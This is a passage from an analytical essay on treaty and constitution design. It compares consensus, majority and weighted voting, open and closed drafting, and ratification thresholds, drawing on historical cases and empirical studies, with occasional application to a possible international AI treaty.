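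To prevent a repeat of the dispute once the treaty exists, a large group of states, including the African Group and the EU, has proposed an article, published by UNEP, that would let the treaty's members decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. Because the article would be part of the treaty, no state could join and then block adoption of the voting rule, as happened with climate change.

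### Weighted votes

Consensus gives every state a veto, which no state has under ordinary voting. Some organisations instead give more influence to the states whose participation matters most. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) surveys them, but it is a rough note that relies partly on conversations with language models, so it is more reliable on the outlines of these structures than on the details.

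The International Monetary Fund (IMF) assigns votes mainly by the size of a country's economy. Amendments need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, the only member with more than 15 per cent, can block them. The World Bank weights votes by members' capital. ITER, an international fusion power project, weights them by contribution, which gives the EU 45 per cent. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, once weighted votes by use.

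Weighted voting is far more common in running organisations than in writing their founding treaties. Before a treaty exists, states have to agree on what to count, and each prefers a measure on which it scores well. Agreement is easier when the organisation spends money, because a government can hardly object to those who contribute more having more say over the spending. It is harder when the organisation regulates its members. Forethought reports that the International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, did not use weighted voting and failed to bring in the United States.

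Some treaties keep one vote per state but add a veto for named members. Amending the UN Charter takes two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Amending the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty takes a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state that has joined. A veto protects powerful states as well as weighted voting does, without requiring a formula for the weights. Other states find it much less attractive because it names the privileged states and is very hard to change when power shifts.

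### Demanding rules or wide membership

Consensus can bring more states into a treaty, while majority voting can produce a stricter one. Suppose nine states are negotiating a rule to reduce some harm. The most reluctant state will cut its own share of the harm by at most 10 per cent, the next by at most 20 per cent, and so on up to 90 per cent for the most willing. Each state joins any treaty within its limit and ignores a stricter one. Under consensus, the strictest possible rule is a 10 per cent cut, and all nine states join. Under a two-thirds vote, six states can adopt a 40 per cent cut, and the three most reluctant stay out.

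| | Rule adopted | States joining | Total cut if all nine cause equal harm | Total cut if the three reluctant states cause 80% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 10% | 9 | 10% | 10% |
| Two-thirds vote | 40% | 6 | 27% | 8% |

Voting does better than consensus as long as the six willing states cause more than a quarter of the harm. Mines are more like the case of equal harm, since almost any country can lay one. Advanced AI looks more like the last column because its development is concentrated in a few states.

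The example makes two assumptions that favour consensus. The first is that reluctant states join once they get their way, but governments can weaken a treaty and then not ratify it. Alexandra Harrington, who chairs a task force on plastics at the International Union for Conservation of Nature, told Bryce that an early vote forces governments to show whether they mean to take part at all. The second is that a treaty has no influence on outsiders, although the mine ban apparently affected the United States. The example also leaves out two possible drawbacks of voting. An outvoted state may stay away from later talks, and outsiders may gain business by not joining.

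Statistical evidence for the trade-off is mixed. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues tested it in 2013 on a large set of environmental treaties. Treaties with more precise obligations had fewer members, as the theory predicts, but monitoring and enforcement clauses were not associated with lower membership, and treaties that offered poorer countries assistance attracted more members. These results suggest that governments worry more about what they have to do than about who checks, and that drafters can sometimes attract members with money instead of weaker rules. They do not prove that inspection is harmless to membership, since negotiators tend to include it only when they expect states to accept it.

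Evidence on the voting rules themselves is weaker. Forethought summarises a survey in which staff of international organisations rated the organisations with consensus rules as worse at solving problems. It also reports, mostly from theory, that states join and obey organisations with unanimity rules more readily. In data on about 300 organisations, small ones and those concerned with security were more likely to use unanimity. States therefore seem to insist on a veto where they have most to lose, so a simple comparison of results would wrongly attribute to the veto some problems caused by the difficulty of the subject.

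States can also have both kinds of treaty at once. Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out of the mine ban but are bound by the milder rules on mines that the consensus forum adopted in 1996. Velin expected these rules to keep the four states talking about mines, which the ban could not do. Russia has nevertheless used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine, so its membership in the weaker agreement has done little to protect people there.

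## Closed and open deliberation

Under consensus, fear of public blame keeps reluctant governments quiet only if outsiders can find out who objected. Every drafting body therefore has to decide how much outsiders may see. Transparency involves three separate decisions: whether people can watch the sessions, whether the body publishes its drafts and records, and whether the public can submit proposals.

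A body can be open in one way and closed in another. The committee that sets American interest rates meets in private but publishes a transcript five years later. Martin (2025) recounts in *Elite Fractures, Public Capture* that the Soviet government published a draft constitution in 1977 and organised some 1.5 million meetings to discuss it. However, citizens could not see how the Communist leadership settled the text.

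### Philadelphia and Paris

The delegates at Philadelphia in 1787 agreed at the start to keep their debates secret. James Madison later explained that members who had taken a position in public would have felt bound to stick to it for the sake of consistency. In private, "no man felt himself obliged to retain his opinions" once he had stopped believing them. In Elster's view, the delegates knew their own weaknesses and adopted the rule to guard against vanity.

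The French assembly of 1789 to 1791 debated in front of spectators. Radical delegates insisted on voting by roll call, so that they or the spectators could note who had opposed radical measures and circulate the names in Paris. Many delegates spoke and voted against their convictions out of fear. Elster thinks this fear did much to defeat proposals for an upper house and an absolute veto for the King.

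Elster argues that secrecy shifts a body from arguing towards bargaining, because in private nobody has to present a demand as good for the public. But secrecy also improves the arguing that remains, because people can admit that an opponent has persuaded them. Madison's notes on Philadelphia contain some very good arguments and some very hard bargains, while the French records contain neither, since every speaker claimed to be defending the public interest.

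The French assembly met in public, so its members had to bargain elsewhere. In late August 1789 three radical leaders, Barnave, Duport and Alexandre Lameth, met three times with the moderate Jean-Joseph Mounier. They offered him an upper house and an absolute veto for the King. In return, the King would lose the right to dissolve the assembly, the upper house could only delay laws, and conventions would revise the constitution periodically. Mounier refused, and the assembly then rejected both the upper house and the absolute veto. He said he would not compromise on principle, but later historians think he was sure of winning anyway. He may also have doubted that the three could deliver the votes, which would have been reasonable because every delegate had to vote by name in front of a crowd.

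Two assemblies are limited evidence for a theory, and these two differed in more than publicity. Philadelphia had a few dozen delegates and France had more than a thousand. The French delegates also feared violence, which is different from fearing that they would look inconsistent. Elster addresses violence separately and recommends that constituent assemblies meet away from the capital and other major cities.

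### Why negotiators hold out in public

In *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004), the political scientist David Stasavage uses a model to apply a similar argument to international negotiations. In the model, voters cannot be sure that the person negotiating for them shares their aims. If voters can watch the talks, the negotiator has a reason to take a tough line to prove loyalty, even when a softer one would serve voters better.

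Suppose a delegate can accept a deal worth 6 to the country or demand one worth 9. The other side will agree to the demand 40 per cent of the time. Otherwise the talks fail and the country gets 2. On average the demand is worth 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.8, so a delegate who cares only about the country accepts the deal worth 6. Now suppose voters are watching and suspect anyone who gives way, which lowers the value of accepting to the delegate from 6 to 4. The delegate then makes the demand, the talks fail 60 per cent of the time, and the country is 1.2 points worse off on average. If the talks are closed, voters see only the final text and cannot tell which concessions were avoidable, so the delegate accepts.

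*Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* presents another model, in which voters are unsure of a negotiator's skill at reading the other side rather than the negotiator's loyalty. The result is similar. Less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively when voters can watch, to look more skilled than they are.

Publicity can also strengthen the bargaining position of the side that is being watched. In the model from *Open- versus closed-door negotiations*, one negotiator represents a constituency that can see the offers and call off the talks after a rejection. This makes the other side less likely to reject an offer. A delegation that asks for open sessions may therefore want bargaining power rather than accountability.

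At a treaty conference, closed sessions probably help bargaining more than persuasion. Madison's fellow delegates could change their minds and vote accordingly, but a diplomat who is persuaded still has to persuade a ministry at home. Closed sessions do let diplomats suggest a trade without their countries' newspapers reporting it as a surrender.

### What closed doors hide

Secrecy protects bad concessions as well as sensible ones. In the example above, a delegate might accept a deal worth 3 because a company has promised them a job afterwards. Voters who see only the final text cannot tell that a deal worth 6 was available.

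Secrecy also makes it easier for some members to trade votes at the expense of others. Suppose three parties are drafting a constitution. One clause gives party A a gain of 4 and costs B 1 and C 5. Another gives B a gain of 4 and costs A 1 and C 5. If A and B vote for both clauses, each gains 3 and C loses 10, so the three together are 4 worse off. In public, A and B would have to explain why each clause is good for the country, which would be difficult with clauses like these. Elster accepts this objection to secrecy. He writes that partisan interests and vote-trading become prominent under total secrecy, and he thinks the Philadelphia convention had too little publicity.

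Elster later became less sure that anyone could find the right amount of publicity. In *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*, he says that publicity limits the role of self-interest but can inflame passions, and that a designer may not know how to weigh one effect against the other. Some kinds of publicity, though, give voters useful information without exposing anyone's concessions. From 1789, for example, French assemblies published the names of members who did not answer roll calls, hoping to shame them into attending.

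Secrecy may also weaken a text's legitimacy, meaning people's belief that they ought to accept it. People who distrust the drafters have little reason to believe that a process they could not see was fair.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Some of the best evidence on how publicity affects discussion comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the US Federal Reserve. The committee had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help prepare minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had transcribed them and kept the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts and to release future ones after five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought nobody would read their words with what they said once they knew the transcripts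 would be published.

Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members voiced less disagreement with the chairman after 1993, which gives his warning some support. But a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of publication from the effects of other changes at the time, such as changes in the economy.

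Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tried to deal with this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*. They followed the 19 members serving in late 1993, using four years of meetings on either side of the change. They reasoned that newcomers should react more than veterans, because publication matters most to people whose reputations are not yet settled. They compared the two groups by difference-in-differences, the method used in the study of 128 constitutions, to remove the effect of anything that influences the whole committee at once, such as a recession.

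The table covers the part of each meeting in which members debated what to do about interest rates. Changes are percentages of the average before publication.

| Per member, per meeting | Average change after 1993 | Extra change for a newcomer, compared with a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +30% | +17% (could be chance) |
| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | −29% | −52% |
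| Numbers mentioned | +45% | +78% |

Members talked longer, interrupted one another less and asked fewer questions, and newcomers changed the most. Some of the average drop in the number of statements may be artificial, because the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993 and may have removed short interjections. Comparing newcomers with veterans mostly avoids this problem, since the editing applied to everyone. Newcomers also kept to fewer topics and became slightly less likely to disagree with Greenspan. However, when Hansen and colleagues applied this stricter comparison to Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent, the effect was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

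Publication also had a good effect. In their prepared remarks on the economy, early in each meeting, newcomers cited more data and raised a wider range of topics than before, relative to veterans, which suggests that they were preparing more. To see which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how much the topics a member raised recurred in colleagues' later remarks. Newcomers gained influence on this measure, including on Greenspan. The researchers conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity.

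That conclusion is less secure than the finding that debate became stiffer, because influencing the topics of debate does not necessarily mean influencing decisions. The committee's members also share a goal and disagree mainly about the facts, whereas constitution drafters often want different things. Better preparation therefore probably helps drafters less, and the loss of candid exchange probably harms them more. Committee members changed their behaviour even though nobody outside would read the transcripts for five years.

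### An experiment in Vietnam

For *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (2012), Edmund Malesky, Paul Schuler and Anh Tran randomly selected delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly, and an online newspaper published profiles of those delegates' performance in sessions where members question ministers. On average, the profiles had no detectable effect on how delegates behaved. But in provinces with more internet use, profiled delegates participated less in later sessions and were less likely to be re-elected.

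Delegates in a one-party state answer mainly to the party leadership, which may not welcome awkward questions being published. The result therefore has little relevance to an elected assembly in a democracy. It is more relevant to a treaty conference, where many delegates answer to such governments. Publishing transcripts of a conference might lead Norwegian diplomats to prepare better but Vietnamese diplomats to speak less.

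### Open drafting and democracy in 138 constitutions

Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi (2015), in *When Talk Trumps Text*, studied the 138 constitutions they counted as new between 1974 and 2011, in 118 countries. They split each process into drafting, debate and ratification, and rated public participation at each stage as decreed from above, mixed, or open. They measured the level of democracy afterwards, mainly on the Polity index, which runs from −10 to +10. They did not measure how quickly drafters agreed or how long the constitutions lasted.

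Countries that made their constitutions by decree at every stage averaged −3.2 on the index, while those with an open process at every stage averaged +5.3. More participation was still associated with more democracy up to ten years later, after adjusting for earlier democracy, income, ethnic diversity, foreign aid and other factors.

Openness mattered most during drafting. More open drafting was associated with a Polity score about 2.2 points higher in the first three years and 3.2 points higher in years four to six. Openness during debate or ratification had no clear effect on the score. Democracy improved in 82 per cent of the countries with open drafting, but in 45 per cent of those that consulted broadly only at the later stages. Eisenstadt and colleagues argue that powerful people reveal their intentions at the start, and that letting the public in later does not make up for a closed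 beginning.

These results do not show that drafting sessions should be public. Eisenstadt and colleagues rated drafting as open if it met any one of three conditions: systematic input from civil society, strong transparency, or drafters chosen in a free and fair special election. An assembly chosen in such an election would qualify even if it met entirely in secret. Only 17 constitutions had open drafting, and specially elected bodies wrote about ten of them. The finding may therefore be mostly about who drafts a constitution, not whether the public can watch.

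Countries heading towards democracy are also more likely to choose an open process. Eisenstadt and colleagues tried to correct for this by using the number of general strikes in the three years before a constitution. They argue that strikes push governments towards a more open process and affect later democracy only in that way. That is hard to believe, because a strike wave can bring down a government, or frighten the next one into governing more democratically, whatever happens to the constitution. Their better evidence is that only 40 per cent of the countries that used an open process had a positive democracy score beforehand, against 80 per cent afterwards. Open processes were therefore not confined to countries that were already democratic.

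Other researchers dispute the benefits of broad public participation. Donald Horowitz, a political scientist who studies divided societies, said there was "not even a scintilla of evidence" that it makes constitutions more durable or more democratic. His main example is Indonesia, where political insiders wrote a constitution he considers more democratic than a public process would have produced. Eisenstadt and colleagues also cite Jennifer Widner's work on 195 constitutions, which found no link between public consultation and better protection of political rights.

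Tunisia has since become an awkward case for the argument for open drafting, because President Saied replaced its constitution eight years after its adoption. Eisenstadt and colleagues had cited the country as a success, and quoted a leading drafter who said that only an open process could secure the move to democracy. By Martin's count, the assembly gathered more than 2,100 suggestions at 44 meetings.

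### Do public proposals change the text?

Martin's data cover 300 constitution-making processes between 1974 and 2021. In 121 of them (40.3 per cent), the government formally asked the public for its views through hearings, written submissions, surveys or meetings. The share has risen steadily from decade to decade.

Public consultations on constitutions can draw large numbers of people. Brazil's assembly of 1988 received 72,719 handwritten postcards. Cuba reported in 2018 that 78 per cent of the population had taken part in meetings, which produced over 10,000 proposals. Eritrea's constitutional commission held debates with about 158,000 people before it wrote a draft and more than 400,000 afterwards, but the country then became one of the most repressive dictatorships in the world.

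Most of this public input seems to have had little effect. Alexander Hudson's *The Veil of Participation* (2021) compares public submissions with the texts that drafters adopted, and finds that the public rarely changed much. It had more influence where political parties were weak or stayed out of the drafting. Strong parties arrive with their own positions and have already bargained over them, so public submissions have to compete with existing deals.

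Governments have reasons to consult the public even if they ignore the answers. Martin finds that in democracies, consultation is mainly used by majority factions and newcomers who want public backing for a break with the past, while in autocracies, ruling coalitions use it to preserve power-sharing arrangements that suit them. About half of all consultations took place after the government had released a draft. By then people have something concrete to react to, but the main bargains have usually been made.

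Evidence from real cases conflicts on whether consultation makes people accept the result. Tunisians who took part in the constitutional process were more likely to support the constitution, but people who follow politics and like the process may be more likely to take part. In Uganda, participation taught citizens more about democracy and made them more sceptical of their government.

Survey experiments avoid that problem because the researcher decides who takes part. In a 2021 experiment, 1,299 people in Britain, the United States, Australia and Canada read a complete draft constitution and, three weeks later, a slightly revised version. Asking people to comment on the draft did not make them more supportive overall, and it made Americans less so. But people who read that tens of thousands of citizens had commented, and that the drafters had considered the comments carefully, supported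 the constitution more than others who saw the same text.

A companion experiment altered five short articles to match or contradict what each person had asked for. People who got everything they wanted were no more supportive than the rest, and those who got what they wanted on only some articles were, if anything, slightly less supportive.

People seem to care more about whether the process looks fair than about whether they spoke or were heard. This helps honest drafters, but it also helps dishonest ones, because a government can describe a fair process without running one. The constitutions in these experiments were imaginary, so the respondents had nothing to lose. A party that expects to lose power under a real constitution will probably give more weight to the text than to the consultation.

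### Iceland's open process

Iceland combined all three kinds of openness. After its banks collapsed in 2008, a forum of about 950 people, most of them chosen at random, met in 2010 to discuss the values a new constitution should express. Voters then elected 25 people to write it, and sitting members of parliament could not stand. The Supreme Court annulled the election over flaws in how officials had run it, and parliament responded by appointing almost all the winners to a constitutional council.

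Iceland's constitutional council broadcast its full meetings, posted successive drafts online and took comments through its website and Facebook. Hudson found that public proposals had more influence in Iceland than in Brazil or South Africa, as one would expect given that political parties had no seats on the council. The council finished its draft in about four months in 2011, and its members approved it unanimously.

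This is evidence that publicity does not always prevent agreement, but the models of public bargaining explain the result quite well. The council's members stood as individuals, so they had no party line to defend and no organised constituency demanding proof of their loyalty. They also had little to bargain over on anyone else's behalf.

The bargaining that the council had avoided came later. In Iceland's advisory referendum of October 2012, about two-thirds of voters wanted the draft to be the basis of a new constitution, but only about half the electorate voted. Parliament never adopted the text, and its term ended in 2013 without a final vote. Two successive parliaments, with an election between them, must approve any change to Iceland's constitution, so opponents only had to delay. The party that had most firmly resisted the process returned to government after the 2013 election.

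In Iceland, closed talks with the party leaders would at least have shown early on which clauses could not pass. But they might also have removed one of the most contested clauses, which declared natural resources to be national property and so threatened the fishing industry. The open process won the support of voters, whose vote was only advisory, but did little to win over the parliamentarians whose votes decided the outcome.

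### Closed talks and published drafts

Many drafting bodies bargain in private and show the public the results as they go. Elster recommends closed committees followed by public debate in the full assembly, and thinks the making of Spain's 1978 constitution came closest to the right balance. Spain's drafters kept their committee proceedings secret. They also let parties propose only individual provisions, not whole constitutions, which probably made it easier for the parties to compromise. The parties traded concessions across issues including the role of the Church, regional autonomy and economic policy. In 1931, by contrast, a small majority had imposed its constitution on the rest.

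South Africa combined the same elements differently. Its constitutional assembly published a working draft in 1995 and invited comments nationwide, while the two largest parties settled the hardest clauses in private talks. Both the Spanish and the South African constitutions are still in force, after 48 and 30 years. But people remember these cases because they worked. Nobody has compared many mixed processes with fully open and fully closed ones, and the rating scheme that Eisenstadt and colleagues used cannot distinguish the three types.

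The case for the mixed design therefore rests mainly on how its parts work. A published draft lets outsiders spot a self-serving clause without showing which delegate conceded it. Treaty drafts often work this way already, because the square brackets around disputed words need not show who disputes them. A transcript names the speakers, and the Federal Reserve's experience suggests that this alone makes people more guarded, even when the transcript is published after a long delay.

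The timing of publication also matters. Chile's convention looked chaotic partly because the public saw committee proposals that had no chance of passing in the full assembly. A committee can avoid this by waiting to publish until its text has real support. But if it waits until the drafters have settled every trade, they will be reluctant to reopen anything and the consultation will be a formality.

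Governments negotiating an AI treaty have a further reason to close some sessions, since writing inspection rules may involve discussing where their computing facilities are and how to secure them. They can still publish the clauses that result. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, drafted its AI treaty in a closed group of states over the objections of civil-society organisations. Secrecy mostly keeps drafts from people without access to governments, because AI companies are likely to learn what is in them from the governments they talk to. Publishing drafts would still leave these companies with an advantage, since they can pay lawyers to read each version on the day it appears.

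## Ratification and entry into force

Diplomats may agree on a text in private, but a parliament, a ministry or the voters at home can still reject it. Elster calls this a downstream constraint. Its strength depends on what a state must do to accept the text and how many states must accept it before it binds any of them.

### The second table

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes treaty-making as a two-level game, in which the negotiator bargains both with foreign governments and with the people at home whose support the agreement needs. Those people can normally only accept or reject the agreement, since any change they make reopens the talks abroad. Their approval does not have to involve a formal vote or even be democratic. Japan's military had a say over a naval treaty in 1930, and trade unions can defeat a loan agreement with the IMF by refusing to cooperate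 with the austerity it requires.

Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win approval at home a country's "win-set". Two governments can conclude an agreement only if it lies in both win-sets. Suppose X and Y are dividing 100, X's parliament will ratify anything that gives X at least 30, and Y's will ratify anything that gives Y at least 40. The negotiators can settle on any share for X between 30 and 60. If Y now requires a larger majority for ratification, and the extra legislators insist on 60 for Y, X can get at most 40, so the stricter rule has helped Y's negotiator. If Y requires unanimity, and the last legislator insists on 75, X can get at most 25, which X's parliament will refuse, so there is no deal.

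American negotiators often use the difficulty of Senate ratification, which requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, as a bargaining tool. During the Panama Canal handover talks, the Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators, and President Carter wrote to Panama's leader that further concessions would endanger it. The Senate approved the canal treaties in 1978 with 68 votes. Panama had good reason to believe the warning, but negotiators have an incentive to claim trouble at home whether or not they have any, so it is hard to measure how much the tactic gains them. Putnam gives examples of the tactic but does not test it.

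A ratifier that is hard to satisfy also makes a country's promises less reliable. Putnam distinguishes governments that break their word by choice from those that cannot get an agreement ratified, and he calls the second case involuntary defection. In the trade talks of the 1960s, the United States agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a method of valuing certain imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress refused to approve the change. Other countries became wary of bargaining with the United States. To reassure them, Congress passed a trade law in 1974 that guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on the next agreement.

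The consequences of having no agreement also affect domestic ratification. Putnam expects self-sufficient countries, such as the United States, to make fewer agreements and to bargain harder over those they make, because most of their citizens lose little if talks fail. The leading AI states currently fit this description fairly well. China's negotiators can't cite a Senate that might reject a treaty, but its ministries and security services can presumably make ratification difficult too.

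Disagreement inside a country can make an international agreement easier to reach. Suppose 45 per cent of legislators would accept treaty A but not treaty B, 45 per cent would accept B but not A, and 10 per cent would accept either. Each treaty would get 55 per cent of the votes, so the negotiator could agree to whichever one the other side prefers. If 90 per cent would accept only A, the negotiator could agree only to A. Putnam's main case is the Bonn summit of 1978, where Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices. A minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and the summit helped those minorities prevail. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, "let himself be pushed" into a measure he privately favoured.

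Negotiators who knew exactly what their legislatures would accept would never submit an agreement that was going to fail, so failed ratifications mostly reflect bad predictions. Negotiators weaken many other treaties beforehand or never submit them, and voting records do not show this. Leaders can also trade concessions for support. *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* argues that presidents with a dovish reputation struggle to convince people that an arms treaty is safe, and that they can overcome this by offering well-informed legislators concessions in exchange for their endorsement. President Obama, for example, promised money to modernise the American nuclear arsenal while seeking the Senate's approval for New START, a 2010 arms treaty with Russia.

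### Counting ratifications

When a treaty needs several ratifications, small risks in each state add up quickly. If 13 states each have an 80 per cent chance of ratifying, and each decides independently, the chance that all 13 ratify is 0.8¹³, or about 5.5 per cent. The chance that at least nine ratify is about 90 per cent, which is the sum of the chances of exactly nine (15.4 per cent), ten (24.6), eleven (26.8), twelve (17.9) and thirteen (5.5).

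A unanimity requirement can block a text even when every government is likely to ratify it. If 27 states each have an independent 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them will is only about 25 per cent. Raising that to 90 per cent would require each state to be 99.6 per cent likely to ratify.

Real ratifications are not independent. A war or a recession can change the mood in many countries at once, later states know what earlier ones decided, and some governments make their own ratification depend on a rival's. Suppose that conditions are good half the time, when each of the 13 states has a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, and bad the other half, when each has a 65 per cent chance. Each state's average chance is still 80 per cent, but the states are now more likely to ratify together or fail to ratify together.

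| Ratifications needed, out of 13 | States decide independently | States share good or bad conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 75% |
| 11 | 50% | 54% |
| 13 | 5.5% | 26% |

Conditions that affect all the states raise the chance of unanimous ratification and lower the chance of ratification under the nine-state rule, but the nine-state rule is still about three times as likely to succeed. Drafters can improve the odds under any rule by writing a text that suits the most doubtful states. Unanimity usually requires such concessions, which this calculation leaves out.

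Slow ratification does not necessarily mean that a government opposes an agreement. The World Trade Organization (WTO) adopts its agreements by consensus, yet its whole membership has never ratified a new agreement or amendment, according to Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023). An amendment on access to medicines took effect in 2017 only for the members that had accepted it, so Côte d'Ivoire and neighbouring Ghana apply different versions of the same agreement on intellectual property. Ghana's government took part in the consensus, so its failure to ratify is more likely due to neglect than opposition.

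### The nine-state rule of 1787

Under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, an amendment needed the approval of Congress and every state legislature. The Articles had taken four years to ratify, and UAGC's *The US Constitution* notes that one state held them up for the last two years. Rhode Island had refused to send delegates to the Philadelphia convention, so a new constitution that needed the approval of all 13 states had almost no chance of being ratified.

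The delegates therefore wrote their own rule in Article VII, which made approval by conventions in nine states enough to establish the Constitution "between the States so ratifying the Same". According to the National Constitution Center, the nine-state threshold prevented a few states from blocking the text, and the delegates chose conventions because the state legislatures, which stood to lose power, might have delayed or defeated it. Nine was three-quarters of the twelve states that had attended, and the Articles of Confederation already required the approval of nine states for major decisions in Congress.

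Delaware ratified first, in December 1787. Massachusetts followed in February 1788 by only 187 votes to 168, after supporters of the Constitution agreed to recommend amendments for the new Congress to consider. New Hampshire became the ninth state on 21 June 1788, which was legally enough for the Constitution to take effect. But a union without Virginia, the most populous state, or New York, which lay between New England and the rest, would hardly have worked. Virginia ratified four days later by 89 to 79, and New York in July by 30 to 27, bringing the total to eleven states.

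The ninth ratification changed the choice for the states that had not yet decided. The first conventions could reject the Constitution and hope to keep the confederation or get a better draft. By the time New York voted, rejection meant staying outside a new country that would form without it. In Putnam's terms, the cost of no agreement had risen, so delegates could accept a text they might otherwise have refused.

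Rhode Island and North Carolina held out longer. Rhode Island called no convention at first and rejected the Constitution in a popular vote in March 1788. North Carolina's convention adjourned without ratifying. The new Congress met without either state on 4 March 1789. According to Annenberg Classroom's *Article VII*, both joined only after Congress passed the Bill of Rights and sent it to the states. North Carolina ratified in November 1789. Rhode Island followed in May 1790 by 34 votes to 32, shortly after the Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

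The holdouts got a concession, but only after the union had started, and they could not stop it by refusing to join. The ratification rule worked because the states outside the union needed those inside it. Rhode Island, for example, was small and depended on trade. A group of middle-sized countries that set up an AI treaty could not put the same pressure on the United States or China, and might come under pressure from them instead.

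### The European Constitutional Treaty

The European Union faced the same problem in 2004 and kept the unanimity rule. The European Convention of 2002 and 2003 had adopted its draft by consensus, and governments signed a revised version, the Treaty establishing a Constitution for Europe, in October 2004. All 25 member states then had to ratify it. An attached declaration said that if four-fifths had ratified after two years and others were having difficulty, the heads of government would discuss the matter, but it did not commit them to any outcome.

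In February 2005 French parliamentarians voted 730 to 66 to amend the French constitution, as ratification required. On 29 May about 55 per cent of French voters rejected the treaty. Three days later about 62 per cent of Dutch voters rejected it in an advisory referendum that their government chose to respect.

The Convention's consensus was real but included only parliamentarians and government representatives, so it was a better guide to how parliaments would vote than to how the public would. Voters also had little to lose by rejecting the treaty, because the existing EU treaties stayed in force. French opponents on the left thought the text too friendly to free markets, while those on the nationalist right thought it took too much power from France. Changing the treaty to satisfy one group would have annoyed the other. Putnam describes the same pattern in 1919, when some Americans opposed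 the Versailles Treaty as too harsh on the defeated powers and others as too lenient.

About ten governments had planned referendums, which raised the risk that ratification would fail. Suppose a parliament ratifies 99 per cent of the time and voters approve 80 per cent of the time. With 15 parliaments and ten referendums, the chance that all 25 countries ratify is about 9 per cent. The 27 members later ratified the replacement through 26 parliaments and one referendum, which would raise the chance to about 62 per cent. The figures are invented, but governments evidently reasoned along these lines.

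Governments signed the replacement, the Treaty of Lisbon, in December 2007. It kept most of the institutional changes but dropped the word "constitution" and the articles on the flag and anthem. Every country ratified it through parliament except Ireland, which had to hold a referendum. Irish voters rejected it in 2008, then approved it in October 2009 after the other governments offered assurances, including that every country would keep a member of the European Commission. The treaty has remained in force since that December, though many French and Dutch voters could fairly complain that their governments had bypassed them.

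By early 2007, 18 of the EU's 27 members, exactly two-thirds, had ratified the original constitution. Under a rule like Article VII of the US Constitution, they might have gone ahead alone. But the EU's existing treaties bound all the members, and a new union without France and the Netherlands, both founding members, would have had to settle who owned the old one. By contrast, the Philadelphia delegates could abandon the Articles of Confederation because hardly anyone wanted to keep them.

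European governments did use a partial rule a few years later. When Britain refused to put stricter budget rules into the EU treaties during the euro crisis, 25 governments signed a separate treaty in March 2012 that needed ratification by only 12 of the 17 countries using the euro. It entered into force ten months later. Irish voters approved this one at the first attempt, knowing that if they voted no, the others could go ahead without Ireland and it would lose access to the euro area's rescue fund. Other things had also changed since 2008, especially Ireland's finances, but the vote fits the American pattern of 1788.

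### How often voters say no

The rejections in France and the Netherlands look unusual beside the worldwide record for new constitutions. Elkins and Hudson, in *The constitutional referendum in historical perspective*, find that voters rejected only 11 of 179 proposed new constitutions between 1789 and 2016, or 6 per cent, but 174 of 451 proposed amendments, or 39 per cent. Chile's two rejections came later and are not in the count.

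Part of the difference comes from which countries hold the referendums. Many new constitutions were put to a vote in countries where nobody could safely campaign against them, while Australia, Ireland and Switzerland account for a large share of the votes on amendments. Australians have passed only 8 of 44 proposed changes since adopting their constitution. Voters in more democratic countries are less likely to approve amendments. The data show no clear link between democracy and approval for new constitutions, but so few have failed that a link would be hard to detect.

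Leaders also avoid votes they might lose. Elkins and Hudson found 68 new constitutions that replaced a text whose own rules required a referendum for amendments. Half of these new constitutions never went to a referendum. Voters may also be more likely to approve a new constitution than an amendment, because few people read a whole constitution, and those without a clear opinion tend to say yes. An amendment is short enough for voters to read and find something they dislike.

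In five of the 11 failures, a law, a court or an earlier commitment more or less obliged the government to hold the vote. In four others, in Uruguay, the Seychelles, Albania and Zimbabwe, a ruler or ambitious executive chose to hold the vote and misjudged the result. The other two were a Dutch vote in 1798, about which little is known, and the first Australian vote, in 1898. A majority of Australian voters backed the draft, but the yes votes in one colony fell just short of the minimum it had set, so the failure was partly due to the ratification rule.

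The 39 per cent figure for amendments is probably the better guide to a referendum on a founding treaty in a democracy. The existing arrangements usually continue if voters say no, as with an amendment, and opponents are free to campaign. In the four referendums on the European constitution, Spain and Luxembourg approved it, while France and the Netherlands rejected it. Four votes are too few to prove anything, but the result is closer to the record for amendments than to that for new constitutions.

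Rejection by voters can lead to a better text. In the Seychelles, the ruling party dominated the commission that wrote the 1992 draft, which tied more than a third of the seats in parliament to the presidential vote. More than 40 per cent of voters opposed the draft, enough to defeat it. The main opposition party then joined the commission, the drafters changed the electoral formula, and in June 1993 more than 70 per cent of voters approved a text that both parties supported. Similarly, French voters rejected a draft by two left-wing parties in May 1946 and accepted a revised one in October.

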